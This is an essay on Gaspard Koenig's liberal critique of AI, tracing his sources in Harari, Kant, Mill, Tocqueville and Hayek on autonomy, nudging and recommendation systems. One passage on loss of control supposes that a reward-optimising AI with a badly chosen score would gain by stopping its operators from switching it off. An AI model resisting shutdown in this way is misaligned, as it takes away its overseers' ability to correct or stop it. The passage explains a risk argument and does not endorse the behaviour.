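# Gaspard Koenig's liberal philosophical sources and how they frame the AI question

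## Koenig's question: can liberalism survive machines that choose for us?

Gaspard Koenig, born in 1982, is a French philosopher, novelist and essayist who has promoted classical liberalism for much of his career. He founded the think tank GenerationLibre in 2013, and in 2019 he published *La fin de l'individu* ("The End of the Individual"), an account of his journey among the people who build and study artificial intelligence. He argues that AI endangers the individual who decides for himself. In his view, rights, markets, voting and criminal responsibility all presuppose such individuals, and people who get used to letting software choose for them may in time stop being individuals in this sense.

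Classical liberalism makes individual liberty the first aim of politics and limits the power of state and society over the person. In a founder's statement for GenerationLibre, Koenig says that he discovered it through philosophers, many of them French, and that individual freedom is indivisible, covering politics, social life and the economy. Autonomy means governing oneself by one's own reasons instead of taking direction from others. Free will is the power to choose between alternatives in a way that makes one responsible for the choice. For example, a patient who always does what the doctor orders may have free will but show little autonomy.

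A nudge is a change in how options are presented, such as a pre-ticked box on a form, that steers people towards one option without forbidding the others. Utilitarianism is the view that the right act or rule is the one that produces the most well-being overall. In Napreenko's *ChatGPT — the Antonym of Wikipedia*, an interview published by the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog in October 2023, Koenig explained his distrust of utilitarianism with an example. Five people stand on the fifth rung of a ladder. Four climb to the seventh and one drops to the third, so the average rises from 5 to 6.2 and the move counts as a gain. He sees the same logic in navigation apps, which may send a driver along a route that helps traffic as a whole but not that driver.

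### A liberal among the engineers

Koenig studied philosophy at the École normale supérieure in Lyon. According to *Gaspard Koenig* (2016), an interview about his think tank, GenerationLibre, he wrote speeches for Christine Lagarde when she was finance minister and then advised the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development in London on strategy. GenerationLibre's *Our purpose* gives an average annual budget of 350,000 euros and a total of 108 reports and studies. Its proposals included a universal income. In *Nature et liberté en 2050*, the transcript of a talk he gave in November 2024, Koenig (2026) says that nobody adopted the proposals, that the party he launched afterwards also failed, and that he gave up political action. He had hoped to run for president in 2022 but could not collect the 500 endorsements that candidates need.

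For the book, Koenig met 125 specialists over several months, including researchers, investors, legislators and artists. He recounts travelling west around the world, from Cambridge and Oxford through the United States to Shanghai, Beijing and Tel Aviv, and home via Copenhagen, in *Das Ende des Individuums*, Tobias Roth's German translation, published in 2021. A Russian edition followed in August 2023.

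The result is as much reportage as philosophy. Koenig admits that he never got past the introduction of the standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, and that he often arrived in a city with half his diary empty. A reviewer for the French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin found it slightly irritating that he presents himself as a philosopher and an heir of Tocqueville, and thought him closer to the journalist Jean-Jacques Servan-Schreiber. Koenig gathered his evidence about the technology as an outsider, before chatbots built on large language models reached the general public.

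### Harari's challenge

Koenig takes his question from the historian Yuval Noah Harari's bestseller *Homo Deus*. As Koenig retells it, Harari's argument starts from the sciences, which have come to treat free will as an illusion. That view alone changes little, because people can doubt free will in principle and still vote. AI gives the theory practical effect. An algorithm with enough data comes to know a person better than that person does, and proposes more rational decisions than the person would reach alone. Connected devices increasingly make people's judgments for them, and life becomes comfortable and predictable.

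At that point liberal institutions lose their basis. Someone who is less and less the author of his actions has little use for a vote, and it is hard to see why he should accept criminal responsibility. The principle that the customer is always right also fails if an algorithm has produced the customer's wants. Harari asks whether democracy, the free market and human rights can survive such devices, and according to Koenig, he answers no.

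Only one step of this argument depends on AI, the claim that an outside party can predict and steer what a person chooses. If science has shown that nobody ever had free will, no machine can take it away, and the vote rested on an illusion in 1850 just as it does now. A liberal could therefore accept much of what the scientists say and still resist Harari's conclusion. Koenig does roughly this. Enjalbert (2019), reviewing the book for the French monthly *Philosophie Magazine*, reports that Koenig borrows the American philosopher Daniel Dennett's compatibilist view that a choice can have causes and still be free. A person owns a choice by reflecting on the intention behind it and controlling the process that leads to it. A driver does so when he prefers a detour to the optimised route, and so does a reader who fixes the list of books from which a shop draws its recommendations. Enjalbert points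 out that this is demanding, since people need time, money and skill to keep choosing this way.

Why begin with Harari at all? Koenig's reason is personal. He calls himself a liberal who defends an autonomous individual, free in his decisions and responsible for his acts, and who therefore assumes "a kind of" free will. He lists four things that this idea justifies in Western societies:

- the rights of the individual
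- the mechanisms of the market
- the right to vote
- criminal justice

He adds that the United States Supreme Court treats free will as a condition of the whole legal system. Each of the four institutions has other defences (deterrence, for instance, can justify punishment without appeal to free will), so the list is best read as a claim about how liberals have justified them. This claim explains why he thinks Harari's argument undermines the foundation of liberalism, including both Kant's autonomous subject and Mill's freedom to err.

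Koenig also complains that his fellow liberals have fought the enemies of technology for so long that their enthusiasm for progress keeps them from assessing this risk. He makes an exception for the investor Peter Thiel, who likes to say that AI is communist because it centralises. After the crash of 1929, liberals had to give up an overly radical idea of laissez-faire and accept some regulation, and Koenig believes AI should now make them question the primacy they give to individual rationality. He writes that perhaps not every voluntary act is free. This idea is difficult for classical liberals, who usually judge freedom by whether anyone has used force, because a nudge involves no force. Koenig calls the outcome a "turnstile society", in which people pass through one convenient gate after another and accept a little more guidance each time.

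Koenig ended his journey in Tel Aviv, where he discussed the question with Harari. In October 2023, he told Napreenko that he had chosen Harari's ideas because they were timely and open to dispute.

### The machine as imitation

Koenig's picture of AI comes from a hoax. In 1769 Wolfgang von Kempelen built a chess-playing automaton in Turkish dress, which beat famous opponents across Europe with the help of a human player hidden in the cabinet. Amazon later gave the name Mechanical Turk to a platform where tens of thousands of freelancers do small tasks such as sorting pictures. Koenig thinks the joke is accurate, because people are still doing the work for which the audience admires the machine.

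Koenig argues that AI reproduces results but not processes. He first heard this idea from Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, who told him that the term "neural network" is a metaphor, much as an aeroplane's wings are a metaphor for a bird's. Koenig's usual example is that a child who has seen one cat can recognise cats from then on, while a program needs a vast number of pictures that people have already labelled. The program ends up with millions of numerical weights that nobody can restate as a rule or a concept. He applies the point to a claim in a 2018 headline that an AI had beaten fifteen leading Chinese doctors at diagnosing brain tumours. He objects that thousands of doctors had labelled tens of thousands of scans to train it, so it is unsurprising that together they outperformed fifteen colleagues.

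This picture explains his impatience with larger fears. In March 2023 Elon Musk and thousands of others signed an open letter asking for a pause in the development of advanced AI. Koenig answered within weeks in a newspaper column. He wrote that the signatories feared a superintelligence that would surpass its makers, escape them and perhaps destroy life on earth. In response, he recommended the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who stresses the living body's role in thinking, through processes such as homeostasis, by which an organism keeps its inner state stable. On this view, people can give things meaning and make decisions because they have living bodies. A disembodied superintelligence would have no purposes, and so could "want" neither good nor harm. He called the thinkers who fear it modern dualists, who believe that a mind can exist without a body.

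Mass unemployment worries him as little. He told Napreenko in October 2023 that chess is more popular than ever, even though machines have long beaten people at it. He thinks the jobs that will disappear are the pointless ones that people already perform like automata. The chess example is weak support for this view, since spectators watch chess because humans are playing, while a firm that needs a contract translated has no such reason to prefer a human translator.

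Koenig said of the moratorium that he disliked pauses "for invented reasons" and that few AI experts had signed. His own column weakens the second claim, since the signatories it names include Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, and Stuart Russell, the textbook author Koenig had visited in Berkeley for the book. The column also misidentifies the philosopher Nick Bostrom as an astrophysicist.

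Koenig did, however, want governments to intervene quickly against a different danger. He had asked ChatGPT for philosophers' remarks on compost and received a splendid quotation attributed to Rousseau's *Emile*, but he read through the book and found nothing like it. He argued in 2023 that a system that gives millions of users statements without traceable sources could dissolve the idea of truth.

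### What the argument from the body leaves out

People who fear a loss of control over AI can grant Koenig that machines have no bodies and feel no desire. "We are creating something that is capable of replacing us, even destroying us," says the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, as Storchan (2026) quotes him in *L’IA est-elle en train de nous remplacer ?*. That fear requires only a system that is very good at picking actions to raise some score. Koenig himself describes such training when he explains reinforcement learning, in which a program receives a "reward" for good results and adjusts its behaviour. If a capable system of this kind is given a badly chosen score, preventing its operators from switching it off makes a high score more likely, just as protecting its queen makes a chess program more likely to win.

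Purposes can come from sources other than homeostasis, even if homeostasis may well explain where human purposes come from. Engineers give software purposes every day. Koenig's main worry depends on this, since the recommendation systems he objects to steer what people watch and buy without having bodies or wishes. His reason for setting aside the danger of losing control of AI is therefore inadequate. How probable a real loss of control is remains a separate question, which depends on how capable the systems become and how well their makers can specify and check the goals they pursue.

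His account of the machine is also dated. By late 2026 AI systems had solved open problems in mathematics, for which there was no human proof to copy. They now also work as agents that carry out long software tasks, which is very different from sorting cats. In France, the essayist Raphaël Doan had already attacked the idea that AI is mere "frozen knowledge" in *Et l'IA créa* (2026). He accepts that the models learn from existing data but points to their success with mathematical problems.

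Koenig's formula is partly right. These systems still depend on an enormous stock of human work, and what happens inside them may be quite unlike human thought. But he was wrong to infer that their intelligence is therefore an illusion. He should have seen this from LeCun's comparison with aeroplanes, which fly, though not as birds do.

### Deference to a machine that is good at its job

SKEMA Business School's *Conference of Gaspard Koenig* (2020), an announcement for a lecture he gave that January, says society should be cautious about AI because it will erode people's capacity for critical judgement, whether or not anyone believes it will destroy humanity. Its examples are choosing a film and following a map. Neither example requires the software to be stupid, and Harari's challenge assumes an algorithm whose proposals are better than one's own. If AI merely mimicked thought, and did it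 badly, a sensible person would learn to ignore it, whereas good advice tempts people to stop weighing the options for themselves.

Koenig's own habits show the independence he is trying to protect. In October 2023 he said he studies a route on Google Maps before setting out and tries to memorise it, so that he finds the way himself. He was happy, though, to let an app identify plants from their leaves. He considers technology neutral and objects to particular commercial uses of it. He held to this view in the talk of November 2024, when ecology had become his main subject. He said there that AI may help with the ecological transition but is not the heart of the solution, and that technology does not forge our destiny. Early societies took up the plough, refused it, or used it for half the year, according to the values they had chosen.

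Koenig applied the older worry to generative AI in February 2025, during the Paris AI summit, in an opinion piece that Worldcrunch published in English. A Microsoft Word update had installed Copilot, an assistant that offered to write for him. He called it "the Waze of thought", after the navigation app, and warned that "a human who ceases to exercise free will eventually loses it". He mentioned neurological studies of drivers whose decision-making brain areas had atrophied from following an app all day, but he did not name the studies, so they are weak evidence for his warning.

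Koenig makes two complaints in the piece, and a better model could resolve only the first. He says that Copilot pulls a writer's prose towards the statistical average, which is a problem of quality. He also says that signing an email one did not write is an abdication of dignity. This second complaint applies however well the machine writes, because he objects to handing over the work of finding one's own words. He therefore demands that using AI remain a conscious choice, for purposes that users define themselves.

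As machines improve, people do give up more by holding this position. Memorising a route takes a driver a few minutes, but a patient who insists on his own judgement against a more accurate diagnosis may damage his health.

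## Kant and Mill: why deciding for oneself matters

In the prologue to his book, Koenig predicts that AI will deal the final blow to free will, and with it to the Kantian ideal of the autonomous subject. He writes that convenience will triumph and people will give up the freedom to choose, to rebel and to be mistaken. He says Mill would have called the last of these "the freedom to err". In a footnote, he credits a similar phrase, the "right to err", to the twentieth-century historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin, who coined it when writing about Mill.

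The idea that people should decide for themselves needs a defence, because it can lead to worse decisions, as when a patient overrules a better diagnosis. Kant and Mill give different reasons for preferring one's own decision even then, although Koenig names them one sentence apart, as if they stood for the same ideal.

### The comfort of immaturity

In his 1784 essay *What Is Enlightenment?*, Kant defines enlightenment as the way out of immaturity, the inability to use one's own understanding without someone else's guidance. This immaturity is self-incurred when a person has enough understanding and lacks only the courage to use it. Kant thinks most people stay immature out of laziness and cowardice. He imagines a man who has a book that thinks for him, a pastor who acts as his conscience and a physician who prescribes his diet, and who says, "I have no need to think, if only I can pay."

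Kant then explains why immaturity lasts. Self-appointed guardians keep people in leading strings, like toddlers, and warn them that walking alone is dangerous. The danger is small, since a few falls would teach anyone to walk, but seeing a fall frightens people out of trying again. Immaturity eventually becomes second nature. A person who has never had the chance to use his understanding really cannot use it, and may have grown fond of his dependence.

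Koenig makes a similarly structured argument when he warns that people eventually lose their free will if they stop exercising it. But Kant's guardians have to frighten people, while Koenig's argument works with laziness alone, since a navigation app only has to be pleasant to use.

Kant's essay gives Koenig less support on everyday choices. Kant writes mainly about religion, and he demands the freedom to argue in public, as a scholar does before his readers. People may still have to obey in their official roles. An officer must carry out his orders and a clergyman must teach his church's doctrine, though both may publish their objections. A commuter who follows an app to work every day and then criticises it in a newspaper has used his reason in the way Kant most wants to protect. But Kant also holds that people may postpone their own enlightenment only for a time and may not renounce it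 for good. This limit helps Koenig more than anything else in the essay, because his turnstile society consists of small surrenders that nobody intends to be permanent.

### Choice as exercise

In the third chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), Mill asks how far a person should defer to custom. Customs deserve some deference because they are evidence of what experience has taught other people. But those people's experience may have been too narrow, they may have misread it, or they may have read it correctly and arrived at a custom that does not suit the person deciding. Even a good custom that suits a person adds nothing to his development if he follows it merely because it is the custom. Perception, judgement and "discriminative feeling" (roughly, discernment) grow only when a person makes choices, as muscles grow only with use.

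A film suggestion from recommendation software resembles a custom, since it distils what many other viewers have liked. More data can widen the experience behind the suggestion, and personalisation can fit it to the viewer. Mill's last objection would still apply, because a viewer who simply accepts even a good suggestion gets no practice in choosing.

Later in the chapter Mill imagines machines in human form that could build houses, grow corn, fight battles, try cases and even say prayers. He thinks it would be a considerable loss to exchange even the imperfect people of his own day for these automatons. In his view, what sort of people human beings are matters as well as what they do. He compares human nature to a tree, which has to grow on all sides, and contrasts it with a machine built to a model. The passage does not show that handing over a particular task is a loss, because the person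 who no longer grows corn is still there and may find something better to do.

Mill took the ideal behind this from the Prussian scholar and statesman Wilhelm von Humboldt, who wanted people to aim at "individuality of power and development". In the chapter *Of Individuality as One of the Elements of Well Being*, Mill repeats Humboldt's two conditions for it, freedom and a variety of situations. Individuality here means forming a plan of life that suits one's own character.

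A person can do this without making every choice himself. A driver who lets an app find the way may spend the journey wondering whether to change jobs, which matters far more to his plan of life than where to turn left. Koenig therefore needs the further claim that small choices train people for large ones, and that the habit of deferring spreads from choosing routes to choosing careers. This is plausible, but Mill's comparison with muscles does not prove it, since people who take the lift at work can still exercise elsewhere.

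### Why error belongs to choice

Berlin's phrase fits a consequence of Mill's view, that the liberty to choose includes the liberty to make mistakes. Choosing exercises a person's judgement only if he can choose wrongly. If someone else removes every bad dish from a menu, that person has done the judging, and the diner can pick a dish without using his own judgement.

Some mistakes are mistakes only by somebody else's standard. The coast road may take twenty minutes longer, which would bother a courier, but a tourist may choose it for the drive itself. A doctor may know far better than his patient whether a tumour will respond to treatment, but not whether another six months of life are worth the side effects to that patient. The right to err is strongest on questions about what a person wants from life, and weaker on matters of fact. Mill allowed for this when he argued that an official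 could pull a man back from a bridge known to be unsafe, if there was no time to warn him, because the man did not want to fall into the river.

Harari gives a harder case from his own life. According to *Vive l'arbitre libre*, a review in Le Quotidien du Médecin, he says AI would have let him discover earlier that he was gay and spared him a good deal of torment. Few people would defend those years as useful practice in judgement, and the right to err does not require them to. It leaves a teenager free either to go on being wrong or to ask a machine what it has detected about him. The reviewer grants that Harari may have a point, but objects that algorithms remove chance, which people need to avoid repeating themselves.

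Apps have not abolished the legal right to err, since a driver can still leave the suggested route at any junction. Koenig fears that people will keep this right but lose the ability, or the wish, to use it. His claim goes further than the traditional liberal one, which was directed at censors, policemen and disapproving neighbours.

### A moral law or a plan of life?

Kantian autonomy demands more than thinking for oneself, because it means that a rational will gives itself the moral law. Kant developed this idea in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*, a year after the 1784 essay, which does not use the word "autonomy". He tests a principle of action by asking whether one could will that everybody act on it. Borrowing money on a false promise to repay it fails the test, because nobody would believe such promises if everyone made them. In *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age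 Of AI*, an essay in the magazine Noema, Cavalli credits Kant with making autonomy the cornerstone of human dignity. He describes Mill's idea separately, as a private sphere safe from intrusion by society and the state.

The examples of films and maps in SKEMA Business School's announcement have to rest on Mill's idea of individuality, because choosing a film has nothing to do with Kant's moral law. A taste for westerns or for coast roads is what Kant calls an inclination, and acting on it without a machine's advice isn't enough to make someone autonomous in his sense.

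Explaining other examples in the book does require Kant. The legal scholar von Ungern-Sternberg (2021), in *Gaspard Kœnig, La fin de l'individu*, reports that Koenig foresees law without responsible persons, because automated enforcement makes respect for the law unnecessary. A car that cannot exceed the speed limit keeps its driver within the law but gives him no occasion to obey it. Kant cared about this difference between doing what duty requires and doing it because duty requires it. Koenig's complaint about signing a machine-written email is also closer to Kant, because Koenig appeals to dignity.

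Koenig can use both thinkers, but their arguments are not interchangeable. Mill's argument covers taste, work, love and travel, and it lets people decide how much they want to choose for themselves in each. Kant's argument is stricter and covers less. It implies, for example, that a judge who lets software pass sentence is still responsible for the sentence.

### From *libre arbitre* to *arbitre libre*

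Harari denies that anyone has free will, which is a problem for the Kantian half of Koenig's case, because Kant held that morality presupposes a free will. It is less of a problem for the half that draws on Mill, whose argument for letting people choose would stand even if every choice had a cause. Mill opens *On Liberty* by saying that his subject is civil or social liberty, not "the so-called Liberty of the Will".

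The usual French term for free will is *libre arbitre*. Enjalbert reports that Koenig finds this notion too ambitious and reverses the words, calling the view he borrows from Dennett *arbitre libre*, a free arbiter. This shifts the stress from freedom to arbitration. A free arbiter learns what causes act on him and decides where in his life AI may operate and on what principles. Enjalbert cites Leibniz, who thought that the connection between causes and effects gives people a way to escape fate instead of condemning them to it. For instance, a reader who understands why he keeps buying thrillers can change the habit.

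Whether this answers Harari depends on which of his claims one considers. Mises Wire's *Objection, Professor Harari! Logic Proves the Existence of Free Will* quotes him as writing in 2018 that free will is a myth inherited from Christian theology. In an interview the following year, he called human beings "hackable", explaining that to hack a person is to understand him better than he understands himself, and so be able to anticipate his actions and manipulate his desires.

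Koenig has a good answer to the charge that free will is a myth. Sceptics often cite experiments that the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet ran in the 1980s. As Cavalli describes them, electrical readings showed the brain preparing a finger movement hundreds of milliseconds before volunteers reported an intention to move. Dennett thought that such findings probably revealed only a time lag. The findings count against a will that starts from nothing, but Koenig does not claim to have one. A review of *Determined* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises a similar objection to the book's author, the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky, who counts a will as free only if it is independent of a person's whole biological past. The philosopher Alfred Mele said that this sets the bar "absurdly high", and the reviewer agrees.

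The word "hackable" poses a bigger problem because it implies manipulation, which takes away freedom by Koenig's own test of whether people control the process that leads up to a choice. Prediction alone does not, since a woman can freely refuse a bribe even if a friend knew for certain that she would. People may not notice that they have been manipulated. Researchers at Lund University asked volunteers to pick the face they found most attractive and then handed them a different one. Most did not spot the switch, Cavalli reports, and gave reasons for a choice they had never made. A reader who draws up his own list of books, as Koenig suggests, may likewise be defending tastes that earlier recommendations gave him.

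*Arbitre libre* therefore helps people explain what is wrong with a hacked choice, but it does not guarantee that they will recognise one. Harari could accept Koenig's definition and still predict that fewer and fewer people will meet it.

### Stoicism 2.0

Koenig recommends a set of personal habits, which he described to Napreenko as a "2.0 Stoicism" modelled on the sixteenth-century essayist Michel de Montaigne. Montaigne wrote about a greedy craving for news that makes people rudely interrupt a conversation to open a letter. He recognised the craving in himself and used discipline against it, as the ancient Stoics had done with painful passions. Koenig has turned off every notification on his phone, and he switches the phone off in the mornings while he writes. He also suggests anonymising searches so that old queries do not shape new results. He does without geolocation and memorises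 routes from Google Maps, so that he can use the machine's information but still decide for himself which way to go.

Stoicism suits Koenig, who has given up on *libre arbitre*. According to La Vie des idées (2022), the Stoics invented the will as a power of decision but placed it in a determinist world. *Le Second Âge de l'individu* also cautions that they did not see the will as a faculty of free choice in the modern sense. Koenig wants their discipline but not their withdrawal. He blames a Stoic tradition for Europe's suicidal hostility to technology, according to von Ungern-Sternberg's summary of Koenig's chapter on the continent.

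Discipline has limits, and Montaigne would be little help in a case Koenig asked Napreenko to imagine. Someone buys a projector to watch films from a computer and finds that it works only with Netflix, Google Play and YouTube. The buyer has to sign in to Gmail and then gets a flood of suggestions.

### The self among others

Surroundings also shape the person who chooses. Cavalli quotes the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis, who called it "just nonsense" to picture an autonomous person as free of all external influence. Cavalli also cites the psychologist Carol Gilligan and later feminist scholars, who argued that the ideal of rational independence reflected a male idea of the self and left out care for others. The political philosopher Michael Sandel attacked the "unencumbered self", a person who supposedly exists before and apart from his social ties. Cavalli proposes treating autonomy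 as a scale from 0, complete determination, to 1, self-determination. People move along it as their circumstances change, so protecting autonomy means redesigning the feeds and notifications that influence them before they start to deliberate.

Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou apply a similar view to generative AI in *The Intercepted Self* (2025). They hold that people become who they are through parents, friends, colleagues and tools, and they worry about software that anticipates, or "intercepts", a person's initiatives. They discuss a definition of the AI assistant as a program that acts for its user in line with his expectations, and so should avoid surprising him. Unlike a human secretary, the software has no standpoint of its own, yet it helps form its user's habits. Mill's concern with growth gives a liberal reason to share the worry, since an assistant that never surprises its user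 may keep him from changing much.

Liberals can reply that Kant and Mill never thought of the self as separate from its surroundings. Kant thought that few individuals would escape immaturity on their own, but that a public left free to argue would almost inevitably enlighten itself. Mill treated custom as evidence and accepted Humboldt's view that people need varied situations to develop. Both could admit that other people shape a person's judgement and still insist that the person should have the last word. A woman who learned her politics from her parents still casts her own vote. Schiller and colleagues themselves say that a relational approach is "not in opposition to individuality" and explains what makes individuality possible.

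Cavalli concedes even more, since he defends informed consent, the presumption of personal responsibility in criminal law and the protection of private conscience as achievements, and rules out any paternalistic redesign of behaviour. But someone has to design the better surroundings he asks for, and a liberal will want to know by what standard. The natural standard is whether people can examine the influences on them and refuse them, which is very close to Koenig's *arbitre libre*.

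The relational critics are right, however, that private discipline is not enough. Switching off a phone takes a firm will, and someone whom software has trained since infancy may not have one. Koenig partly accepts this. He argues that people should have a right to own their personal data, and Enjalbert adds that they must be able to move it between services. Koenig also told Napreenko that technology widens the gap between those who study and those whom algorithms manipulate from childhood, and that he had proposed a law to keep under-16s off social networks. A follower of Mill could accept such a law, because Mill applied his principle of liberty only to adults. It is harder to know what a liberal should do for an adult who formed his habits this way and says he is happy with them.

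## Tocqueville and Hayek: guidance from the centre

The French aristocrat Alexis de Tocqueville studied the United States in the 1830s because he expected Europe to become democratic too. He feared that the citizens of a democracy might enjoy being looked after, so an adult who happily lets software run much of his life would not have surprised him. A century later, the Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek gave liberals another reason to distrust guidance from the centre, which is that those who give it cannot know enough to do it well. Koenig quotes Tocqueville openly, but Hayek's influence on him is harder to establish.

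### America then, China now

Tocqueville went to America in 1831, officially to inspect its prisons. *Democracy in America*, which came out of the trip, describes how equality had changed the country's laws, families, religion and ways of thinking. Von Ungern-Sternberg sees Koenig following Tocqueville's example in the chapter that takes institutions one at a time and predicts what each would become without free will, such as an art without artists or an economy without a market. In May 2020 Koenig told the magazine Valeurs actuelles that he prefers confronting his ideas with reality to debating theory with his peers. He had gone to Colorado to study drug legalisation, to Finland for its open prisons and to China for AI.

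Koenig told Napreenko that Tocqueville went to America to learn how democracy would work in the future, and that today one has to go to China to learn how a society governed by AI will work. Koenig found the optimism in China contagious, and it reminded him of France in the late nineteenth century. Some Europeans living in China had begun to praise facial-recognition cameras in schools. He wants Europe to study China as a counterexample, so that it can give a reasoned answer when someone proposes the same thing at home. France had already approved smart cameras for the Olympic Games.

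The comparison is looser than Koenig makes it sound. Tocqueville thought equality was coming to Europe whatever anyone did, so Europeans could see their future in America. Koenig believes each society chooses how to use its machines, in which case China shows only what one society has chosen.

Koenig also takes his tone on AI from Tocqueville. Near the end of *Democracy in America*, Tocqueville asks readers to face the future with a "saving fear" that keeps them watchful and ready to fight, rather than with idle terror. Koenig quotes the line to explain why he is neither an optimist nor a pessimist about AI and does not want to ban it. He points out that Tocqueville never proposed going back to aristocracy.

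### A government that keeps people in childhood

Tocqueville describes the danger that warrants this fear one chapter earlier, in the fourth part of the second volume (1840). He says the old words "despotism" and "tyranny" do not fit it, and later readers have called it soft despotism. He imagines a crowd of people, equal and alike, each absorbed in small pleasures and almost a stranger to the others. Above them stands an immense, protective government that provides for their security, foresees their needs and manages their main concerns. It would resemble a father's authority if it prepared them for adulthood, but it keeps them children. It seldom forces anyone to act. Instead, it covers society with a web of small, uniform rules and bends people's wills without breaking them, until all that remains is to "spare them all the care of thinking and all the trouble of living". The citizens console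 themselves with the thought that they elected this guardian.

In the same chapter, Tocqueville considers it especially dangerous to take away people's freedom in minor matters, and is inclined to think liberty less necessary in great things than in small ones. He argues that a government rarely overrules people on something large, and they notice when it does. Guidance in small things reaches them every day, so they gradually stop using their own will, and then choose even their rulers badly. Koenig needs this claim to get from choosing routes to choosing careers, a step that Mill's comparison with muscles could not prove. Tocqueville offers it as a prediction, without evidence that would satisfy a psychologist.

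Other writers have applied the chapter to AI. Cosmos Institute's *Greatness and the Machine* warns of a "Tocquevillian Singularity" in which people are so comfortable that they have no will left to break. Koenig comes close to this when he fears, as Enjalbert reports, that people "stunned by comfort and efficiency" will slide into servitude. In the 2020 interview he complained that the French system constantly treats people as infants, then quoted Tocqueville's remark that Americans learned to tame the dangers of liberty by enjoying a dangerous liberty. But he was criticising the French state there. The parallel between soft despotism and AI is the reader's, though Koenig, who quotes from the next chapter, almost certainly noticed it.

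The parallel is also imperfect, because Tocqueville's guardian is a single government backed by law, while several companies compete to guide people's choices, and anyone can delete an app. But Tocqueville's citizens could at least vote their guardian out, which users can't do with a company.

### What the centre cannot know

In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), Hayek asks how a society can use facts that no one person knows in full. A shipper knows which steamer would otherwise sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which opportunities will be gone next week. A planning office would receive such facts too late, and some could not be reported at all. Prices allow people to use them anyway. If a source of tin dries up, or somebody finds a new use for the metal, its price rises and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without learning why. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023)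 notes that this critique of planning has supported objections to all kinds of regulation for decades.

In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) Hayek extended the point from prices to freedom in general. He wrote that the case for liberty rests chiefly on the fact that everyone is unavoidably ignorant of most of what their success depends on. Since nobody knows who will come up with something useful, everyone must be free to try. HumanProgress' *AI Can't Replace Free Markets* quotes him as saying that freedom is valuable because it leaves room for "unforeseen and unpredictable actions". Hayek accepted that if people knew everything, including their own future wants, there would be "little case for liberty".

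Koenig's chapter on an economy without a market describes something very like this. In von Ungern-Sternberg's summary, the market disappears because an algorithm distributes resources optimally. Reading Koenig's worry about AI through Hayek is a reconstruction, because Koenig's known remarks about Hayek concern other matters. In 2020 he listed Hayek among the liberals who had favoured a basic income, and in the 2016 interview *Gaspard Koenig* he named him when explaining how ideas reach public debate.

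Some of Koenig's statements invite a Hayekian reading. In *Données personnelles*, Bellanger and Koenig (2018) debated whether people should own their data, and Koenig said that even a market in tiny payments would supply information, which is what a market is for. In 2020 he contrasted progress with optimisation. He described progress as unexpected, spontaneous and often starting with a local experiment, whereas optimisation is reinforced by algorithms and leads only to a "sterile efficiency". According to Bourdeau, in *L'idée d'ordre spontané ou le monde selon Hayek*, Hayek built his whole theory on the idea of spontaneous order.

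### If a machine could gather the knowledge

The Hayekian defence of liberty, unlike Kant's, depends on how much planners can find out, and technology may change that. APG's *AI and the upside-down world* (2026) reports that the Financial Times columnist Martin Sandbu has asked whether AI undermines the strongest argument against a planned economy. New Left Review's *The Calculation Debate in the Age of Big Data* discusses a book that clearly favours markets but expects data to replace prices as the economy's main organising principle. Each advance in what planners can find out weakens Hayek's case but not Kant's, because Kant's objection to letting a physician prescribe a man's diet does not depend on the physician being ignorant of medicine.

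Hayek's followers reply that collecting facts was never the planner's only problem. In a 1968 lecture, Hayek called competition a discovery procedure, a way of finding out things that nobody would otherwise know. A restaurant owner does not know whether her street wants Georgian food until she has opened and people have paid for it. Neighbours who have never tasted it do not know either, so there is no demand yet for a sensor to detect. In *Markets and Machines*, Boettke and Giguère argue along these lines that AI cannot replace the market's process of discovery. The French edition, IEDM (2026), notes that wartime planning, scientific management and cybernetics each raised the same hope of mastering the economy.

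*An Agent Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* (Martinelli, 2024) adds that abolishing the market also abolishes entrepreneurs, whose initiative neither AI nor careful planning can recreate. This part of the reply is less convincing now, because after AI's successes in mathematics it would be rash to assume that AI could never think of a new kind of restaurant. But it would still have to open the restaurant to find out who came. New ideas therefore need trials, even when an AI proposes them.

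For Koenig this is a serious limit. The argument from discovery justifies protecting experiments, but a society can have plenty of experiments while most of its members let software choose for them. The software can even run the experiments itself. In *Digital Feudalism*, an excerpt from the book that ForkLog published under the spelling König, Koenig describes a small-scale example he came across when he met Alex Elias, the founder of Qloo. The company uses a person's taste in music or films to predict which restaurants or dates they will like. Elias had added a "diversification factor", which surprises users with some randomness, and criteria that users can set themselves. A Hayekian would welcome the randomness because it reveals preferences nobody knew about, but only the criteria leave the user in charge. Elias admitted that giving users this control made his product less efficient and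 less profitable.

Koenig defends competition on different grounds from Hayek. He told Napreenko that more competition meant more efficiency in the industrial economy but means less with AI, which is why China builds huge monopolies and pools their information in a "data lake". On this point he agrees with the planners against Hayek's followers. He still wants competition because he regards it as "an aspect of personal freedom".

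### When consent is not enough

Market liberals usually take a voluntary exchange as good evidence that both sides gain from it. Koenig doubts this evidence when an algorithm has shaped what one side wants, so he says an unforced act may still not be free. He told *Valeurs actuelles* that after the discoveries of psychology and neuroscience, nobody can keep repeating that *homo economicus* is by nature rational and responsible for his choices. He would redefine freedom, in Montaigne's phrase, as power over oneself.

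In 1961 Hayek answered a related argument by the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who had written that firms use advertising to create many of the wants they then satisfy, and had concluded that satisfying those wants is not urgent. Hayek replied that people learn almost all their wants from others. Nobody is born wanting to read novels, and novelists help to create that wish, but literature is still important. He added that competing producers can influence what a consumer wants, but none of them can determine it. Koenig's case depends on this last point. A poster makes the same appeal to everybody who passes it, while a recommendation system can try many appeals on one person and keep those that work. Experiments, rather than an argument about free will, would have to show how close this comes to determining what that person wants.

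Hayek also likened deception to coercion in *The Constitution of Liberty*, because a deceived person becomes the unwilling tool of someone else's purposes. A liberal can object to hidden steering on that ground alone, but Koenig needs a new theory of freedom to object to the many nudges that are neither hidden nor false.

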